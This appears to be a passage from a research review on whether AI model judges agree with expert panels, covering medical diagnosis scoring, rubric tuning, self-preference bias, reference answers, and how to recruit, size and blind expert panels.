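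Li and colleagues then tuned the rubrics on human writing. In each round, they gave a model the current instructions for writing rubrics, the average gap between the human and AI scores, and the cases where the human section had lost. The model then proposed new instructions to raise the human sections' scores relative to the AI ones. The team used eight papers for tuning and kept five for checking. On those five, the human sections began 4.2 points behind the AI ones and were 2.76 points ahead after five rounds. The new rubrics rewarded economy, careful choice of detail and keeping to the section's purpose.

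The team tuned the rubrics with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as the judge, but the rubrics also worked with GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the tuning. When it used the new rubrics, GPT-5.6 also scored the human sections higher, by 1.79 points on the papers kept for checking. A weaker judge, Qwen3.5-27B, still ranked AI text above human text on stories and Wikipedia articles, even with rubrics tuned for those genres.

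The result is useful, but it doesn't show that the tuned judges assess papers as scientists would. The study's "experts" were the people who wrote the published papers, and no panel compared their sections with the AI ones. The team assumed that the human version was better and searched for rubrics that scored it higher. The new rubrics might therefore detect human writing rather than good writing, even though the instructions warned against "superficial tells".

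Li and colleagues checked for this by sorting human papers by writing quality. With the tuned rubrics, well-written papers beat GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poorly written ones by 0.37. That order is expected if the rubrics measure quality. But even the poorly written papers won, and GPT-5.6 can presumably write a better abstract than some scientists, so the rubrics may measure both quality and human authorship.

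The team did hold blind comparisons with human readers, but these tested whether the tuned rubrics could improve AI writing. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to write sections that scored well on the rubrics and compared its work with the original model's. The researchers preferred the trained model's sections for their own papers by 16 to 2, and its story continuations by 19 to 1. So the rubrics led to better AI writing, at least in the judgment of the people who developed them. No one has yet tested whether experts prefer human sections to those by GPT-5.6, though a blind panel could settle this fairly cheaply.

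### Three models and two panels of doctors

Medicine has produced the most favourable comparison with professionals. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, used records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. For each of 300 patients, a panel of two specialists studied the full record and agreed on a diagnosis. The panel then scored one AI-written diagnosis from 1 to 5 on four measures: the diagnosis itself, the list of possible conditions at admission (the *differential diagnosis*), the reasoning, and how safe it would be to treat the patient on that basis. The panels also scored 30 of the hospital doctors' own diagnoses.

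Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, all released in 2025, scored the same diagnoses, and the team averaged their scores. The team gave the models the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning as an answer key, but not the patient's record. A second panel of specialists scored 30 of the AI diagnoses using the same information as the models, which gives an estimate of how well human experts can do this task.

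| | Diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and first panel (about 330 diagnoses), Spearman correlation | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Second panel and first panel (30 diagnoses), Spearman correlation | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Models' lead on the same 30 diagnoses, Spearman correlation | +0.12 | +0.31 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Models' lead on the same 30 diagnoses, weighted kappa | −0.05 | +0.09 | +0.17 | +0.05 |

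The models' lead looks too large in the top two rows, because those rows cover different numbers of diagnoses. The fairer comparison uses only the 30 diagnoses that both the models and the second panel scored. Rouillard and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from those 30 to see how far chance could explain the models' lead. The models had the higher correlation in 99.7% of samples for reasoning, but in only 76% for diagnosis. The models and the second panel were nearly tied on diagnosis and safety when measured by weighted kappa, which also penalises differences in score level. These results support the conclusion that the models matched the second panel, but not that they were better on every measure.

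Averaging the three models' scores probably explains only a small part of the lead, since each model alone had a correlation of about 0.64 or 0.65 for diagnosis, compared with 0.68 for the average. Perhaps the doctors on the second panel also found it harder to treat their colleagues' diagnosis as the truth over their own opinions, while the models followed the key.

The models scored about a point lower than the first panel on every measure. Rouillard and colleagues corrected this by replacing each model's raw scores with those the first panel typically gave to similar diagnoses, while keeping the order of the model's scores. On most measures, the corrected scores were closer to the first panel's than the second panel's were. However, the second panel's scores were not corrected, and they might also have moved closer to the first panel's if they had been.

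Safety errors matter especially because a judge that calls a dangerous diagnosis safe could cause harm. Rouillard and colleagues counted cases where the first panel gave a safety score of 1 or 2 and another judge scored the same diagnosis at least three points higher. The models together made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses and the second panel on 16.7%. But the second panel's rate comes from one or two mistakes, because it scored only two of the diagnoses on which anyone made such an error. The models' low rate also comes partly from their strictness, since a judge that gives nearly everything a low safety score will rarely call a dangerous diagnosis safe but will raise many false alarms.

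The specialists' diagnoses were not always right either. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), the two most senior panels reviewed both diagnoses in 20 cases where the first panel and the AI models disagreed most, and favoured the AI models overall. These were extreme cases, so they don't show how often the specialists were wrong in general. But when the panel's diagnosis is wrong, a judge that follows it will mark down a correct diagnosis, and the validation will count that agreement as a success.

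In an earlier study in Rwanda that Rouillard and colleagues cite, even the best model judges reached the level of local experts on only 4 of 11 criteria. They also did worse with text in Kinyarwanda and missed demographic biases that local doctors noticed.

### Noticing what a patient left out

The models in Johannesburg were too strict, but those in another medical study tended to be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A careful reply should recognise that information is missing, ask for it, or at least avoid a confident answer. Four models replied to each conversation, and the same four then judged whether each of the 200 replies was suitably cautious.

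Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or what the model judges had decided. Afrasyab, a physician, also rated them, but the comparison with the independent clinicians is more informative.

| | Replies judged suitably cautious | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
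| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Stricter clinician | 52% | – | 0.47 |
| More lenient clinician | 70% | 0.47 | – |

The judges' apparent leniency depended heavily on which of the two clinicians they were compared with. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other, and Grok was slightly stricter than that clinician.

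The two clinicians had a kappa of 0.47 with each other. Grok agreed with them about as well, with an average kappa of 0.50, while the other three judges averaged 0.33 to 0.35. But with only 50 replies, the plausible range for Grok's kappa with the stricter clinician runs from 0.30 to 0.77. A larger study should confirm Grok's result before anyone relies on it.

All four model judges approved 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of these and the more lenient one rejected about a sixth. The models evidently missed some of the same problems. Rouillard and colleagues also found shared errors in Johannesburg, where five of the eight severe safety errors were made by at least two of the three models.

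The deletions caused some problems. Afrasyab found that of the 33 shortened conversations behind the 50 replies, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, 14 still contained enough information for an answer, and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help, in which caution hardly matters. These problems don't seem to have caused the judges' leniency. On the 28 replies to clinical questions that did lack important information, the judges' approval rate was 29 percentage points higher than that of the three physicians' majority, compared with 21 points higher across all 50 replies.

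The opposite errors in the two medical studies may come from the different tasks. The Johannesburg models had an answer key, so any departure from it was easy to see and mark down. The judges in Afrasyab's study had to notice omissions without a reference answer. In dietetics, GPT-4 also often failed to mention a missing warning. If the tasks do explain the errors, no single correction for strictness or leniency would suit every medical task.

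### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a model judge's tendency to favour text that it or a similar model wrote. A judge that gives its own text high marks might give everyone high marks, so Afrasyab had every judge rate every model's replies to distinguish self-preference from general leniency.

GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, 16 percentage points more than the other three judges' average of 70%. But it was also more lenient with the other models' replies, approving 83% of them compared with the other judges' average of 78%, a gap of 5 points. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 11 points that general leniency can't explain. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

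With only four models, chance could have produced a pattern like this. Afrasyab tested for this by pairing the four judges with the four models in all 24 possible ways, as if each judge had written the replies of the model it was paired with. The true pairing showed the strongest self-preference of the 24, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. That is the lowest value this test can produce with four models, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

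The effect was still large enough to change GPT-5.5's ranking. As the only judge, GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as too confident, the second-lowest rate of the four models. With the other three judges, the rate was 30%, close to the highest. General leniency explains some of this change, but readers of the original ranking could not have known that GPT-5.5's good position depended on grading itself.

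Rouillard and colleagues also looked for self-preference and found almost none. Their judges scored diagnoses from the same company's models at most 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale, and the differences were not statistically significant. The answer key may have helped, because style is less likely to affect a judge that compares a diagnosis with a key. But earlier research that Afrasyab cites found self-preference even when judges scored replies against objective criteria, and this bias could shift HealthBench-style scores by several points.

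A judge can also favour AI writing in general. In the study of scientific papers, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 tended to prefer each other's sections to the human originals, so a preference for their own text can't be the whole explanation. The two models may have learned similar ideas of what good prose looks like. If so, a researcher who chooses a judge from another company to avoid self-preference will still get one that tends to undervalue human work.

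### Essays and specialist biology

The American research organisation RAND tested model judges on four kinds of work that experts had already graded: 235 school essays, 48 AI answers to advanced biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 AI responses to harmful requests (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, 2026). Two or three trained graders had scored each essay, and three biologists with doctorates had graded each biology answer.

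Giving the model the human graders' rubric in a single prompt was the simplest method and worked best. It reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker model judges. More elaborate methods, such as having a model rewrite the rubric or split it into weighted parts, usually did worse.

For comparison, three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays, and three research assistants with little or no training in biology graded all the biology answers. GPT-4.1's grades were at least as close to the experts' grades as the assistants' were, at less than a thousandth of the cost. RAND describes this comparison as a small, preliminary pilot. The study also lacks a human ceiling, because it didn't compare GPT-4.1's error with that of one expert measured against the others. The team tested models that are now dated (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their smaller versions and Claude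 3.5 Haiku) and left out reasoning models because of their cost and less repeatable answers.

RAND's results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose automatic tuning completely changed the judges' verdicts. The tuning material is a likely reason. Dev and colleagues tuned their prompts mainly on answers that one model wrote and another graded, though an expert checked the grades. Tuning on such examples mostly teaches a judge to agree with other models. Li and colleagues tuned on published human writing, which moved the judge away from the models' usual standards. This is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks were also very different.

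### Answer keys, criteria and taste

In these studies, judges did best on tasks where they had something definite to compare the work with. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the same judges the same works with and without help. The next table shows how often four of their judges matched the experts or annotators. The last task is the only one where chance is always 50%, because some of the others also allow ties.

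| Task and help given | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? No help | 40% | 71% | 60% | 62% |
| Is the final answer correct? With a reference answer | 80% | 82% | 89% | 82% |
| Which research report is better? No help | 38% | 47% | 59% | 60% |
| Which research report is better? With a rubric | 69% | 71% | 72% | 71% |
| Which medical review has more insight? No help | 56% | 41% | 46% | 51% |
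| Which medical review has more insight? With a rubric | 56% | 39% | 39% | 48% |
| Which creative text is better? No help | 51% | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Which creative text is better? With a rubric | 51% | 57% | 58% | 58% |

A reference answer made more difference than a better model. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, was right 80% of the time with a reference answer, while GPT-5.2 was right 71% of the time without one. The doctors' diagnoses in Johannesburg probably helped the models there in the same way. But somebody has to produce the reference. In Johannesburg, two specialists had to diagnose every patient before the models could save them the work of scoring thousands of further diagnoses of the same patients. A poem has no correct version for a judge to compare it with.

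Rubrics raised accuracy on the research reports by 11 to 31 percentage points, but did almost nothing for creative writing and slightly reduced accuracy on medical insight. On another of the benchmark's tasks, judging the content of scientific surveys, a rubric lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 33% to 20% and DeepSeek's from 78% to 61%. In the studies of emotional support, models matched experts well when the prompt spelled out the experts' standard, but these results suggest that a written standard is not always enough. It seems to help when a judge can check it against the text, for example by looking for a missing topic, and much less when each criterion calls for taste. The 14 story tests of 2023 were also written criteria, and the models of the time still failed to apply them as the experts did.

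A preference for AI text explains some of the failures in creative writing, such as the model's choice of its own paragraph over Ernaux's. It can't explain the results on WritingPreferenceBench, where AI wrote both texts in every pair. There the judges seem to have had trouble telling an original piece from a merely competent one. The pairs were also harder than most, because the team had removed the texts with obvious faults. The 90 poems by professionals and beginners had plenty of obvious faults, which may be why Claude 3 Opus, an older model, did so well at telling the two groups apart.

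Newer models have improved much more at checking answers than at judging creative work. Without any help, GPT-5.2 was 31 percentage points better than GPT-4o-mini at telling whether an answer was correct, but less than 2 points better at choosing the creative text that annotators preferred. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 beat GPT-4o-mini by about 20 points on the first task and 7 or 8 on the second. GPT-4o-mini was a budget model even in 2024, so these gaps probably overstate progress on both tasks.

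## Who should sit on the panel, and how should it work?

In Afrasyab's study of medical replies, the model judges looked much more lenient when compared with one clinician than with the other. To show that a model judges as professionals do, a researcher needs more than two experts and a procedure that stops them from copying one another or the model.

### Experience with the right kind of work

Neither a good general education nor expertise in a neighbouring field makes someone an expert judge. Kaufman and Baer point out that an authority on haiku may be a poor choice for judging sonnets. They also think a lesser-known expert who has worked with children may be better suited to judging poems by nine-year-olds than a Pulitzer Prize jury. The ten writers who rated students' short stories for Kaufman and colleagues were well suited to the task because all had published their own work and had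 experience reading student writing.

Recent AI papers often use the word "expert" more loosely. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which tests a system that writes surveys of research, calls its three evaluators "domain experts". All three were AI researchers, but they assessed surveys on 30 topics, nine of them outside computer science. The paper discloses this and adds that the evaluators did not have to verify every technical claim. Still, their approval is weak evidence that a specialist in one of those nine topics would approve. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which tests AI-generated research ideas, used a panel of 105 doctoral students and professors and relied on their self-reported expertise. Separate results for the two groups would show whether mixing them mattered.

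### Credentials and skill

Publications and job titles are easy to check, but they don't guarantee good judgement. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested 123 people from fields such as medicine and ecology at six workshops. Participants first predicted how well they and their colleagues would answer factual questions about their field. They generally expected more experienced people to do better, and their predictions for themselves closely matched their colleagues' predictions for them. But none of the correlations between a person's status and their accuracy was statistically significant.

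Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance, but their results don't rule out a modest link between the two. Each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions. In four of the six workshops, higher-status participants gave somewhat more accurate first answers, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.4.

Other studies differ on which credentials predict accuracy. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, people with a relevant formal qualification were right 85% of the time, but years of work experience made no significant difference. In *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment*, a study of experts who grade a fruit used in Chinese medicine, those with longer careers were more accurate and more consistent, while education made no detectable difference. In *Eliciting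 improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, which tested 76 people in natural resource management, neither title, age nor employer predicted accuracy.

Researchers should therefore test candidates where they can. In medicine, they can use cases with a known outcome. For poems, which have no such outcome, they can check whether a candidate gives similar marks to the same poems a few weeks apart. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how the company Forum AI chooses experts to set standards for its model judges. Candidates work through some cases that already have scores and some ambiguous ones, and the company looks at how carefully they reason, not whether they reach its own answers. This is sensible, because admitting only people who agreed with the existing experts would make the profession look more united than it is and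 set the human ceiling too high.

### Different schools and settings

The ten poets who rated the science fiction poems for Kaufman and colleagues had all answered a notice on a website for alumni of one poetry workshop. They may have shared tastes that other poets don't. If so, a panel drawn from several schools of poetry would agree less, and a model that matched the original ten might not match the wider panel.

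Clinical practice also varies from place to place. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* recommends a panel from one site when a model judge is only for research or teaching. For a judge that could affect patients indirectly, it recommends specialists from several sites. If the judge's output could directly inform care, the panel should come from several institutions, and another study should replicate the result.

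The drawback of a varied panel is that its members disagree more. Kaufman and Baer describe a study of children's musical compositions in which three composers disagreed so much that the researcher could not use their ratings, while music teachers agreed with one another. A validation study that replaced the composers with teachers would show only whether a model judges as music teachers do. If composers really disagree that much, there may be no single professional standard for the model to match.

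### Are quasi-experts good enough?

Quasi-experts are cheaper and easier to find than professionals, and some judge very similarly. In the study of gifted high-school writers, the judgments of the three groups of adult experts (creative writers, teachers and psychologists) correlated with one another at 0.67 to 0.90. The students' judgments correlated with those of the expert groups at 0.62 to 0.80, which is nearly as high. These figures are rough because they come from only 28 poems and 27 stories.

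Training may bring quasi-experts' ratings closer to those of experts. Kaufman and Baer describe an experiment in which five people with a background in psychology looked at drawings and experts' ratings of them, then rated 20 new drawings. Their ratings correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for creativity. But this method requires an expert panel to rate the training examples, and training on one kind of drawing may not help people rate other kinds of work.

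The main argument against quasi-experts is that related knowledge sometimes doesn't help. The psychologists who rated children's collages understood children but not art, and they agreed only modestly with the artists. Kaufman and Baer therefore accept quasi-experts as a compromise between rigour and budget, as long as researchers have evidence that these raters match experts in the relevant field.

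That compromise works better for ordinary creativity research than for validating a model judge, because the claim being validated is about professionals. As an earlier section showed, a model that closely matches quasi-experts may match professionals much less well. Quasi-experts can still test the instructions before the experts see them. They can also rate the works as a separate group, but researchers shouldn't pool their ratings with the experts'.

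### How many experts?

The number depends on how closely single experts agree and how reliable their average needs to be. Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives:

number of raters = [R / (1 − R)] × [(1 − r) / r]

R is the reliability the researcher wants for the group's average, and r is the reliability of one rater. For the poets, r was 0.33, so a group reliability of 0.80 requires 4 × 0.67 / 0.33, or about 8 poets. The table applies the formula to other raters from earlier sections, treating the trained writers' Fleiss' kappa as a rough single-rater reliability.

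| Raters and works | Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 | Raters needed for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, short stories | 0.55 | 3 | 7 |
| Trained writers, human and AI prose | 0.41 | 6 | 13 |
| Poets, short poems | 0.33 | 8 | 18 |
| Students, short poems | 0.12 | about 30 | about 66 |

These are estimates. The 2008 poetry paper also gives a slightly lower reliability for the same ten poets, 0.804 instead of 0.832, without explaining the difference. Using the lower figure, the study would need about 10 poets to reach a reliability of 0.80 and 22 to reach 0.90.

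Thirty students would not be a substitute for eight poets. The students' judgments would be as consistent, but they would measure something other than what poets value.

Panels that use the Consensual Assessment Technique have averaged just over ten judges, with a range from 2 to 40, according to *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* (Baer and McKool, 2014). But ten may not be enough in every field. *A CAT with caveats*, a study of graphic design, reports a group reliability of 0.56 for T-shirt designs and 0.69 for a lettering task. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.80 would take about three times as many judges for the T-shirts and nearly twice as many for the lettering. The best way to set a panel's size is therefore to run a small pilot in the same field.

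Most medical studies of model judges have had far fewer experts. Of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review, 13 (27%) had no human expert, 21 (43%) had between one and four, and five had 20 or more. The median among studies that used experts was three. If three clinicians agreed as well as the two in Afrasyab's study, with a kappa of 0.47, their average rating would have a reliability of roughly 0.73. Six of the 49 studies didn't give the experts' credentials, so readers can't tell whether they were qualified.

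Some panels are much larger. HealthBench involved 262 physicians, and MedHELM, another medical benchmark, had 49 clinicians from 14 specialties. But a large panel doesn't help much if only one or two people rate each work. *Ideation Arena* had 105 panelists but could measure agreement only on the comparisons that at least two of them had judged.

### Rating alone and rating blind

Each expert should rate every work independently before the panel discusses any of them. Otherwise, a senior or confident member may sway the others, which would make the human ceiling too high.

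Discussion can still be useful after the experts have given their private ratings. At Burgman and colleagues' workshops, participants answered privately, saw everyone's answers, usually discussed them, and then answered again in private. Average accuracy improved in all six workshops. Those questions had correct answers, though, and a discussion about a poem might only show who argues best. Researchers can keep both sets of ratings, using the first to measure agreement and the second to learn which disagreements remain after discussion.

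Researchers should also stay off their own panels. Afrasyab, who wrote the missing-information study, was one of its three physician raters and agreed so closely with the stricter of the other two that the majority verdict largely followed Afrasyab's own ratings. Afrasyab therefore used the two independent clinicians as the main reference.

The experts also shouldn't see the model's verdict. In *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of AI assistants that detect anomalies, five experts saw the model judge's score and explanation for each of 370 sampled answers and said whether they agreed. They agreed 93.8% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with agreement between independent ratings, because an expert who would have given an answer 3 out of 5 might accept a 4 that came with a sensible explanation.

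*RobustMAD* defends the method by arguing that giving five separate scores to every answer would have exhausted the experts. That is a real difficulty, but the experts could have given one overall score without seeing the judge's. To guard against bias, the paper used experts who had not helped prepare the questions, but this does not reduce the influence of seeing the judge's score.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used a better method. When the team checked its model judge, the three human raters did not know which AI model a participant had used, what the participant had heard about it, or how the judge had scored the work. The study mainly found that users' ratings of AI models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance, which is also a reason to hide where a work came from.

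The model needs the same blinding, because a famous name could affect its score as it might affect an editor's. Sawicki and colleagues may not have blinded their prompts. Hiding names won't always be enough, because experts may recognise a published poem or guess that a machine wrote the one they are rating. They should report any such recognition or guess after rating, so that researchers can repeat the analysis without those works.

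A blinded panel still needs to judge enough items for its results to be reliable. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. The model judge agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 58% of the time. The procedure was sound, but with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's figure runs from 54% to 80%, so the 10-point difference could easily be due to chance.

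### The same task for people and model

If the experts and the model see different materials or answer different questions, they may disagree because their tasks differ. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), two human raters looked for errors using the same prompt as the model judge.

*Tiny Moves* also used a strict consensus, counting an error only if both people had flagged it. Under this rule, a model that found an error one person had missed would lose credit. The team sensibly also compared the model with each person separately.

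The instructions affect what the study can conclude. Experts in the Consensual Assessment Technique use their own standards, so a model compared with them should get the same short, open question. If the model gets a detailed rubric, the experts need it too, and the study then tests whether the model applies that rubric as they do. This may be what a hospital wants to know, but it is a narrower claim than saying the model shares the experts' judgement.

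The choice of numerical scale can affect how closely model scores agree with human scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models rated 150 items on three scales. Everyone could use fractions, so 3.5 out of 5 carried the same information as 7 out of 10. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score, for all the items and for four of the six sets they came from.

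| Items | 0–5 scale | 0–10 scale | 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Agreement was highest overall on the 0–5 scale, but not for every kind of item. Each set had only 25 items, so some of the differences are probably due to chance, and the students weren't experts in the subjects. The study is therefore weak evidence that 0–5 is the best scale for a panel of poets or doctors. It is still a good reason to choose one scale in advance and use it for everyone, because a researcher who tried all three could report whichever made the model look best.

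### Order, repeats and effort

Each expert should see the works in a different random order, as the poets did in 2008. If everyone read them in the same order, fatigue would count against the same few works at the end, and a poem that followed a brilliant one might look worse to every judge. When experts compare works in pairs, the left and right positions should vary too.

A few works should also appear twice, far enough apart that the experts are unlikely to remember their first rating. The repeated ratings show how much of the disagreement between experts is noise. Suppose two poets' ratings correlate at 0.33, and each poet's first and second ratings of the same poems correlate at 0.6. The correction for attenuation puts the correlation between their views, without the noise, at 0.33 / 0.6, or 0.55. If the repeat correlation were 0.9, the corrected figure would be 0.37, and most of the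 disagreement would be a real difference in taste.

Tired or hurried experts judge less consistently, which lowers the level of agreement among experts and makes it easier for a model to match. Experts need several short sessions to judge a long work, and paying them by the hour is safer than paying per work, which rewards speed.

Experts must also not use AI to do the rating. Suppose an expert's own choices would match the model judge's on 65% of pairs, but the expert copies a chatbot's verdict on a fifth of them. If the chatbot and the model judge always agree, the measured agreement rises to 72% (0.8 × 65% + 20%). A written promise helps, but supervised sessions are a stronger safeguard. Software that detects AI text in written explanations can catch some cheating, but not by someone who copies only a score.

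### Reasons and records

Written rationales can show whether a model and an expert reached the same verdict for the same reasons. However, Baer and McKool say that judges in the Consensual Assessment Technique should not have to explain or defend their ratings. They don't give a reason, but one likely problem is that judges would favour qualities that are easy to put into words. Goldfarb and colleagues do ask experts to write a rationale with each rating, because they want to turn the experts' reasoning into instructions for a model.

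For a validation study, the simplest solution is to collect all the ratings first, then ask the experts to explain their ratings for a sample of works, including the ones they disagreed on. The experts must not change their ratings at this stage.

Researchers should keep and publish every individual rating, with the experts' names removed. An average of 5 could mean that every expert gave a 5 or that half gave a 1 and half gave a 9, and a model that gives a 5 would match the average in both cases. At Forum AI, a senior expert settles ordinary disagreements, and a larger group considers the deeper ones, by majority vote if necessary. This produces one label per item for training a judge, but comparing a model with the settled labels alone would hide how often the experts disagreed.

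Individual ratings also let other researchers check the comparison. Goldfarb and colleagues report in their abstract that two experts agreed on the neutrality of AI news answers with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, and that the model judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus. F1 is a different measure, which combines missed cases and false alarms, so these figures can't show whether the judge agreed with the experts better than the experts agreed with each other. Anyone who had the individual ratings could calculate both kinds of agreement on the same measure.

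### Why not use decisions that experts have already made?

Archived decisions are plentiful and cheap to collect, and the editors who made them often had money or a reputation at stake. But most archives record only one outcome for each work, so a researcher can't see how far the editors disagreed or calculate a human ceiling. An editor may also have accepted a poem because they knew the poet or needed something short to fill a page, or rejected a good one because they had just printed a similar poem.

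Old decisions have two further problems. The model may have seen the published works in training, and professional standards change, so a decision from 1990 might not match what editors would choose now. A live panel applies current standards, and it can judge new works that the model didn't see in training.

The best archives come closer to a panel. Suppose a magazine kept all the submissions for one issue, along with each editor's private vote before their meeting. The same people would have read the accepted and rejected poems at about the same time, and their votes would show how much they disagreed. Sawicki and colleagues suggest testing models on editorial decisions and poetry competitions, and this archive would be a good place to start. It could show that a model judges poorly before anyone pays for a panel. After a successful panel study, it could also show whether the model's ratings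 predict editors' ordinary decisions.

### A lay group for comparison

A separate lay group should rate the same works under the same conditions, to show whether the model follows the experts' standard or the lay raters'. Kaufman and Baer accept lay raters when the aim is to learn how lay people judge. The works on which experts and lay raters disagree are the most informative, and researchers can identify them only if both groups rate every work.

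The lay group will usually have to be larger than the expert panel, because its members agree less with one another. Students are convenient, but they aren't always the right lay raters. For medical advice, patients would be better, since they would have to act on it.

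## Which works should be judged?

Even a well-run panel can give a misleading result if it rates the wrong works. A model judge looks better than it is when the works are easy to judge, and worse when they are nearly identical.

### The spread of quality

Telling a prize-winning poem from a beginner's is easier than ranking ten good poems. The 90 poems, in three tiers of 30, make 4,005 pairs, of which 2,700 combine poems from different tiers. Suppose a judge always picked the poem from the higher tier and tossed a coin when both came from the same one. It would be right on 84% of all pairs but no use to an editor choosing between 30 publishable poems.

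Statisticians call the underlying problem *range restriction*. A correlation usually falls when the works become more alike, and this formula estimates by how much:

r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation between the model and the experts on a varied set of works, and r′ is the expected correlation on a narrower set. The ratio u is the spread (standard deviation) of the experts' scores on the narrower set divided by their spread on the varied set.

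In the varied set, a share r² of the variance in the model's scores follows the experts' scores, and the remaining 1 − r² is error. Halving the spread of quality cuts the first part to a quarter but leaves the error unchanged, so the error becomes larger relative to the real differences between the works.

Claude 3 Opus reached a correlation of 0.87 on the 90 poems, which by this formula would fall to about 0.66 at half the spread and 0.40 at a quarter of it. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula is for ordinary correlations between scores and 0.87 is a rank correlation with three tiers. The formula also assumes that the model's errors are equally large for good and bad works.

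*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model judge with a human annotator on 180 outputs. Among the 90 outputs the judge rated highly, the correlation was only 0.20, and the paper notes that range restriction lowers such figures.

Experts also agree less when works are similar. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.7 on a varied set of works, the range-restriction formula gives a correlation of 0.44 on a set with half the spread in scores. A model that reached 0.44 on the narrower set would then have done as well as an expert, so researchers need to measure how well experts agree with each other on the same works they use to test the model.

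A set of works can also vary too little in quality to test a judge. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts and a model judge gave most answers close to the top mark. Scores from pairs of experts correlated at only 0.16 on average, probably in part because the answers differed so little in quality. The model's scores correlated much better with the experts' average, but 0.16 is very easy to exceed.

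The range of quality in the test should match the range the model will judge in use. A magazine that wants help with its unsorted submissions needs a test with many weak poems, while a prize committee needs one with only strong poems. A general study should include several tiers of quality and report results within each tier and overall. Researchers can use publication venue to choose the works, as long as the live panel supplies the scores.

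Reporting results separately for stronger and weaker work can reveal weaknesses that an overall figure hides. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) compared a model judge's scores for 64 emotional support conversations with ratings by the participants. The overall correlation was 0.40, but the judge's scores were more informative about the better conversations than the weaker ones. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes a similar problem with rankings of search systems, where adding more varied systems raises the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones.

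Each tier has to be large enough to analyse alone. With 30 works, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.66. With 100 works, the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.55.

### Works the model already knows

A model that has read a famous poem in training has probably also read praise of it. The Poetry Foundation, which publishes *Poetry* magazine, has put more than 47,000 poems online. These were a main source for *Sonnet or Not, Bot?*, which gave GPT-4 each poem's title, author and first line and asked for the next five lines. The study counted a poem as memorised if the answer shared any five consecutive words with the original. By this test, GPT-4 had memorised 41% of the poems.

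Models are also more likely to have memorised prestigious works. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (2024) cites earlier research which found that inclusion in a 1983 Norton anthology best predicted whether ChatGPT had memorised a poem. A model could therefore tell acclaimed poems from beginners' poems partly by remembering the acclaimed ones.

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) looked for this effect in literary judgement. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, rated 30 texts ranging from passages by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf to anonymous forum posts. Its reasoning named the author or work for four of the five literary passages and two of the five pieces of magazine journalism, but for none of the 20 texts in the lower tiers. The four literary passages whose author or work it named averaged 9.5 out of 10, while the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*,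 scored 8.

One passage is very little evidence, so Moëll also wrote five new passages in the style of the same authors. The imitations averaged 7.8 over five runs, and the originals averaged 9.3. But the imitations were also worse, as Moëll acknowledges, so the gap doesn't show how much of the originals' score came from recognition.

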